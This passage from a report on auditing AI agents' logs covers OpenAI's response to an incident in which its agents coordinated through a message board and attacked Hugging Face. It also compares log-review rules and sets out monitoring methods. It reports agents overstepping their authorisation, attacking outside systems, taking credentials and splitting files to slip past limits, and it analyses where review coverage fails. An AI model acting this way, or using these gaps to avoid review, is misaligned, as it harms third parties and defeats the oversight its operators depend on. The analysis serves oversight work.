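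The new rule requires someone to establish a reason for letting a run continue, whereas in June the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that agents were using a message board to move through the network, so they could not have called the alert false. If the rule had applied then, they should have paused the run.

Pausing the run might not have been enough. On 5 July OpenAI went further and shut down the service that the agents were misusing, yet the agents were back on the internet soon after the tests resumed. A pause has to last until someone understands what the agents were doing. OpenAI's other changes address this more directly. It is setting out which behaviours staff must report upwards (including unauthorised coordination between agents), which teams must take part in the response, and who can approve a restart.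 Such rules would have provided a way to report the observation made in May.

The rule will also interrupt some harmless runs. If 20 false alarms a week reach staff and they can't clear a quarter of them within half an hour, OpenAI would pause five runs a week unnecessarily. Researchers waiting for results would want the alarms cleared quickly, and staff might start to accept any plausible explanation, as control staff did at Société Générale. OpenAI could check for this by having someone else re-examine a random sample of the alarms that staff marked as false.

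Staff may not follow the rule, given how long they took to stop the agent in the incident OpenAI disclosed in September.

### Outside criticism

The technical report's one general admission about the signals is that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* was harsher, reporting that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The evidence supports Axios, since people at OpenAI had seen the message board at least twice before the attack. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, attributes a stronger admission to OpenAI than the company made. An earlier response might have prevented the breach, but what happened on 5 July suggests that this would have depended on the kind of response.

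Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and according to The Next Web, 15 US states had already told the company to preserve its documents. Outsiders know in some detail why agents joined the attack, but not why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. That explanation is in the company's documents rather than in the agents' transcripts.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did. This would give outsiders a chance to find what a company's reviewers had missed, as they did with Fina's certificates. Those certificates were short, public by design and easy to search by name. Agents' transcripts can run to millions of tokens each, and the OpenAI agents' transcripts contained working credentials and attack methods. A company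 would have to remove such material before publishing, and outsiders would have to trust it not to remove anything else.

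## Rules and practices that get records reviewed

OpenAI extended its monitoring and adopted its 30-minute rule only after its agents had attacked another company. In some industries, rules already require organisations to read their logs. These rules cover US hospitals, businesses that handle card payments and drug manufacturers. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will impose a looser duty on organisations that use high-risk AI systems.

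### What the rules demand

A rule can require an organisation to keep a log, protect it from changes, review it, or show that its reviews detect misconduct. Keeping and protecting the log preserves the evidence, and requiring review gets some of it read. Only requiring the organisation to test its reviews would expose reviewers who read the right entries but don't recognise the misconduct in them.

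The table compares five sets of rules. The HIPAA Security Rule is the US regulation on electronic health information. PCI DSS is the security standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data. The drug manufacturing rules are Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a non-binding statement by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

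| Rules | Keep | Protect | Read | Show that reading works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | At least six months | No duty specific to logs | Monitor the system's operation | No |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Record activity, with no period set for logs | No duty specific to logs | "Regularly" | Only a periodic evaluation of security in general |
| PCI DSS | 12 months | Yes | Daily for critical systems | Only that the review tools are running |
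| Drug manufacturing | With the production records | Yes | With the data, often before a batch's release | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Yes, with no period set | Yes | Monitor and raise alerts | No |

### The EU AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. They would cover an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not one that pays invoices or writes code.

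*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system. For certain biometric identification systems, the log must hold the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

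The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers that have reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. The article does not require anyone to open the logs at set intervals.

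Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must also keep logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. That is short for misconduct that nobody notices at first. Anthropic did not discover a January 2026 incident involving its agents until August, and the first Fina certificate went unnoticed for more than eighteen months.

The European Commission's *Article 72* is the closest the Act comes to requiring that records be read. Providers must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on how their systems perform, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. This could prompt a provider to look for harm that no single transcript shows. Its practical effect depends partly on guidance that the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027.

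The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging, retention and oversight duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it has little to apply to before those dates because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

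Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that introduces a hiring agent in November 2027 could avoid the duties for some time. Companies often replace the models behind their agents, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

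The Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office the power to read some of these records. Where one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the Office will, with some exceptions, supervise the system. It can inspect the company's premises, copy its records and order it to keep documents. People outside the company rarely read an agent's log, so this power may matter more than the retention period.

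The Singapore Consensus applies auditability directly to agents, defining it as keeping an agent's decisions and actions "reconstructible and verifiable" during and after its work. It recommends that developers build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning. Deployers should protect the logs and use them for monitoring and alerts, and whoever runs a multi-agent system should keep the trail coherent across agents. The Consensus describes regulators as converging on logs that are automatic and tamper-evident, but this overstates the EU's requirement, since Article 12 does not require tamper evidence. The Consensus does not specify how often the logs should be read or require any test of the people who read them.

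### Hospitals, card payments and drug factories

HIPAA requires organisations to "regularly review records of information system activity", such as audit logs and access reports (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, version current in June 2026). The rule classes this duty as "required". It classes a mechanism for detecting improper changes to health information as only "addressable", which means an organisation can omit it if it documents why it would be unreasonable and adopts any reasonable alternative. The 2026 proposals for agents' logs mostly put detecting changes ahead of regular review.

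The rule doesn't define "regularly", and it requires organisations to take cost and their own size into account. A hospital that reads its logs every day and one that reads them every quarter could both claim to comply. Regulators do act on the duty, though. The National Law Review reports that BayCare, a healthcare provider, agreed to pay $800,000 and follow a two-year corrective plan to settle a case in which several alleged failings included not regularly reviewing system activity. HHS, the US health department, recommended such reviews in advice published with the settlement.

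According to the National Law Review, a proposed amendment would go further by requiring organisations to test "on a specified cadence" whether their security measures work, for instance by checking logs to see whether staff follow the access rules. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department has moved the target date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. The law firm suspects that only the less controversial proposals will survive.

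PCI DSS version 4.0.1 (2024) requires businesses to review security events and the logs of critical systems "at least once daily". They can review other logs less often if a risk analysis supports it. They must keep logs for 12 months and run software that alerts them if anyone changes existing entries. Since March 2025 they have also had to use automated tools for the daily review, so software checks most of the entries.

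The standard also requires businesses to detect when their log review tools stop working. That would address a fault like the one at Anthropic, where a setting disabled the logging of flagged conversations with contractors for eleven months. The requirement doesn't cover whether a running tool catches anything.

Drug manufacturers tie log review to a decision, such as whether to release a batch. Their audit trails record changes to data, such as a laboratory worker reprocessing a test result. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) compares reviewing an audit trail to looking at crossed-out figures on paper, and says that whoever reviews the data should also review the trail. Where regulations require a data review before a batch is released, the trail should be reviewed by then too. The 2011 version of Annex 11 calls for audit trails to be "regularly reviewed", and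 a much longer draft revision, published for consultation in July 2025, covers the review in more detail.

When an agent's work can wait, a company could require someone to review the log before the work takes effect. For example, it could hold the agent's payments overnight and release them only after a reviewer had checked the log. Skipped reviews would be noticed because the payments would stop. However, the rule would delay payments, and reviewers would be under pressure to approve all of them.

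### Matching routine entries to another record

Companies can also give reviewers less to read by filtering out entries when there is good evidence that they are routine. Cloudflare's 2026 redesign of its certificate alerts is a useful model because the filter doesn't rely on how an entry looks.

The alerts cover more than 650,000 domains. They used to report every new certificate, including those Cloudflare had ordered for the customer, and one certificate could renew six times a year. Yang and Nakarikanti quote a customer who had turned the alerts off: "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." The number of unneeded alerts was also about to increase, because the industry has voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days by 2029.

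Cloudflare's ordering system had a record of the certificates it had ordered, but its alerting system read only the public logs, so the engineers needed an identifier that both systems could compute. The alerting system already computed a fingerprint of each certificate, but the ordering system could not have supplied a matching one before an alert went out. A certificate authority logs a preliminary version of a certificate before it issues the final one, and the ordering system receives only the final one.

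The engineers used the certificate's public key instead:

1. The ordering system creates a new pair of keys for each certificate and stores a digest of the public key.
2. It requests the certificate, and the authority logs it.
3. The alerting system reads the new log entry and computes the digest of the key it contains.
4. If the ordering system has that digest on file, the customer gets no alert. Otherwise the customer gets an email.

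The public logs stay as they were. Customers still get alerts for certificates they upload themselves, because Cloudflare didn't create those keys.

This filter would have shown a reader Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1, because Cloudflare had never ordered them. If Fina had run the same kind of filter against its own orders, it would have hidden all twelve, because Fina's staff had requested them. A match shows only that an entry agrees with an order, so somebody still has to check that the orders are right.

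For an agent that pays invoices, a company could match each payment to a purchase order that a person had already approved. If 9,800 of 10,000 payments match on supplier, account and amount, reviewers have 200 left to read. The purchase orders must be stored where the agent can't create or change them, for the same reason that independent confirmation of a trade can't come from the trader. Most of the work is in connecting the two systems. Yang and Nakarikanti report that understanding how Cloudflare's systems worked took more effort than writing the fix.

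### Controlling what goes into an entry

Limiting what an agent may write also saves reviewers' time. A company can, for example, cap the length of the agent's closing summary or make the agent choose a reason from a fixed list. These limits leave less to read and make entries easier to compare.

Limits can backfire, as when OpenAI's agents split their files into about a million short messages. A cap on entry length therefore needs a cap on the number of entries too. A cap can also cut off the only important line, and a fixed list tends to produce stock answers. It is safer to limit only the agent's narration and keep tool calls and results in full for reviewers to open if needed.

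The harness or the system the agent acts on should supply the fields that reviewers rely on most, including the time, session, requester, operation and affected files or accounts. The EU's list for biometric systems consists of fields like these. If the agent describes a deletion as "moved old backups to the archive", the file server can add "delete, 41 files" to the same entry, and the reviewer will see the contradiction at once.

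Somebody has to build these fields for every tool the agent uses, and the harness can make mistakes, as SWE-agent's did. System fields also can't show why an agent deleted the files or whether a court had forbidden it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI share. It also argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who had delegated what and from how people exercised oversight. Recording who handed over a task and who checked it would help a reviewer with some of these failures.

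### Reading by consequence

Reviewers who can read only part of a log can start with the entries where misconduct would do the most damage, such as payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. PCI DSS similarly requires daily review for critical systems and allows longer intervals for the rest.

Take the earlier log of one million entries, 20 of them bad, and a review budget of 2,000 entries. Reading at random gives a 3.9% chance of opening at least one bad entry. Now suppose that 5,000 entries touch critical systems, that all 20 bad ones are among them, and that reviewers pick their 2,000 at random from those 5,000. Each bad entry then has a 40% chance of being opened, and the chance of opening at least one is

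1 − (1 − 0.4)^20 = 1 − 0.6^20 ≈ 0.99996

If reviewers recognise only 70% of the misconduct they open, they still have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one bad entry. On average they will open eight of the 20, and the other 12 will stay unread unless someone searches for more after the first discovery. The calculation assumes that each bad entry is selected for review independently. If reviewers read whole sessions and all 20 bad entries are in one session, the chance of catching any is only about 40%.

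The result collapses if the bad entries lie outside the chosen group:

| Bad entries that touch critical systems | Reviewers read 2,000 critical entries | Reviewers read 1,500 critical entries and 500 others |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 99.996% | 99.9% |
| 1 of 20 | 40% | 31% |
| None | 0% | 1.0% |

In the bottom row, reviewers who read only critical entries do worse than they would by reading at random. Moving 500 readings to other entries barely worsens the results when the list of critical systems is right, but it improves them very little when the list is wrong.

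Anthropic had this problem when it searched for security tests that had reached the open internet. Its first review covered only 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations, according to *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026). That review missed the January incident, in which a model took credentials from other organisations' systems. A later, far larger search found it. OpenAI's list might have failed in the same way before July 2026, because few people would have thought a service that supplies software packages was critical.

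A company therefore has to keep revising its list. It can add any system involved in an incident, and any session that shares a folder or account with a critical entry. It should select records using the fields the system fills in, since an agent's description of its own work may leave out what makes that work consequential.

### Random checks

A random check gives every entry some chance of selection, including those nobody thought to put on a list. The draw should take place after the agent has finished, at unpredictable times. Fixed dates are a weakness, as the comparison of Société Générale's futures for 31 December showed.

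Random checks are poor at catching rare misconduct, as the table's 1% shows, but they are more useful for estimating how common it is. If reviewers read 3,000 random entries and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one entry in 1,000 is bad, provided they would have recognised a bad one. A log of a million entries could still contain nearly 1,000 bad ones.

Reviewers spend almost all of this time on harmless entries, which is dull and likely to make them less alert. The estimate can also be no better than the population the sample is drawn from, as Fina's sampling showed.

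### Planted test cases

To find out how much misconduct reviewers miss in what they read, a company needs cases with known answers. It can write transcripts that contain misconduct, add them to the review queue without telling the reviewers, and count how many each step misses. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Suppose a company plants 50 such transcripts in a month. The monitor flags 40, the filters pass 20 of those to reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 16, so the whole process catches 32%. With only 50 cases, the margin of error is wide, and the true rate is probably between 21% and 46%.

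This rate lets the company estimate how much real misconduct it missed. If reviewers found eight real cases in the same month, and real cases are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 25 in all, so about 17 went unnoticed. The counts also show what to fix first. In this example the filters lose 20 cases, twice as many as the monitor, so loosening the filters would help more than improving only the monitor.

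Planting test cases may also make reviewers better at finding the real ones, because people miss targets more often when they are rare. But if a company planted one in every ten transcripts, its reviewers' workload would grow by a ninth.

Fake cases should go into the review queue and never into the log, where a tamper-evident design would preserve a false entry permanently. Someone also has to keep a confidential list of the fakes and step in before a responder shuts down a real system over a fictional incident. Realistic cases take skill to write. If they are too obvious, or if reviewers learn to recognise their style, the measured detection rate will be too high. They also test only for kinds of misconduct that their writers have thought of.

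### What GovAI wants companies to publish

To close the gaps in what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their monitoring, GovAI asks companies to report four figures:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attack transcripts that reach human review
- the share of those transcripts that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

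GovAI's fifth recommendation is that companies make their synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they fear. Otherwise, the shares of synthetic attacks that reach review and get escalated are a poor measure of how often real attacks would be.

An outsider could multiply the first three figures to estimate what share of similar attacks the company would catch. The breakdown by deployment also matters, because before July 2026 OpenAI could have reported excellent coverage of its coding agents while its research runs went almost unmonitored.

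These figures leave out false alarms. A company could get every test transcript to human reviewers by sending them all its transcripts, which would overwhelm them, so it should also publish how many harmless transcripts each reviewer reads. The proposals also cover only detection, so they wouldn't reveal a company that escalates an alert promptly and then takes hours to stop the agent. Even so, they would require more than any of the five sets of rules in the table. A regulator could adopt them without specifying how a company should carry out its reviews.

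### Cost, privacy and review for show

Reading 2,000 entries a day at a minute each takes 33 hours, which is full-time work for at least four people. Automated reading also costs money, and it added 20% to OpenAI's computing bill. Lawmakers take such costs seriously, and the European Union justified the Omnibus partly by citing a compliance burden "heavier than expected", which it attributed to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

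Some of these practices take much more work than others. System-filled fields and matching to other records take a lot of work to build but reduce the reading from then on. Fifty planted transcripts a month, at ten minutes each, would take reviewers about eight hours, plus the time to write them. A small company could reasonably start with planted transcripts and spend whatever reading time it has on the most consequential entries. A light review is enough if an agent can do little damage.

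Privacy is a harder objection. Transcripts contain customers' messages and employees' half-finished work. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording vast amounts of information raises concerns about surveillance by companies and governments. Employers who can search a log for an agent's misconduct can also use it to check how hard people work. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but this notice doesn't reduce the surveillance.

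Replacing the content with digests, as Sharif's draft does, protects privacy but hinders review. A better compromise is to show reviewers the system-filled fields first and let them open messages only when those fields give them a reason. The company can log that access too and have someone else review it. In hospitals, reviewing access logs also protects privacy, because it is how a hospital discovers that an employee has been looking at a neighbour's medical file.

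Companies may still review records only to satisfy a rule. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that some teams offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends instead a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalation and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These are better evidence, but a company could have them all and miss most misconduct, since even Société Générale's control staff mostly followed their procedures.

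Planted cases are the best defence against this, because they measure what reviewers catch rather than what paperwork they complete. But a company that has to publish its catch rate will be tempted to plant easy cases, so outsiders should write at least some of them. A vague duty to read logs is still better than none, since it lets a regulator penalise an organisation that never opened them. However, such penalties usually come after a breach, while a failed test would reveal the same weakness before anyone was harmed.
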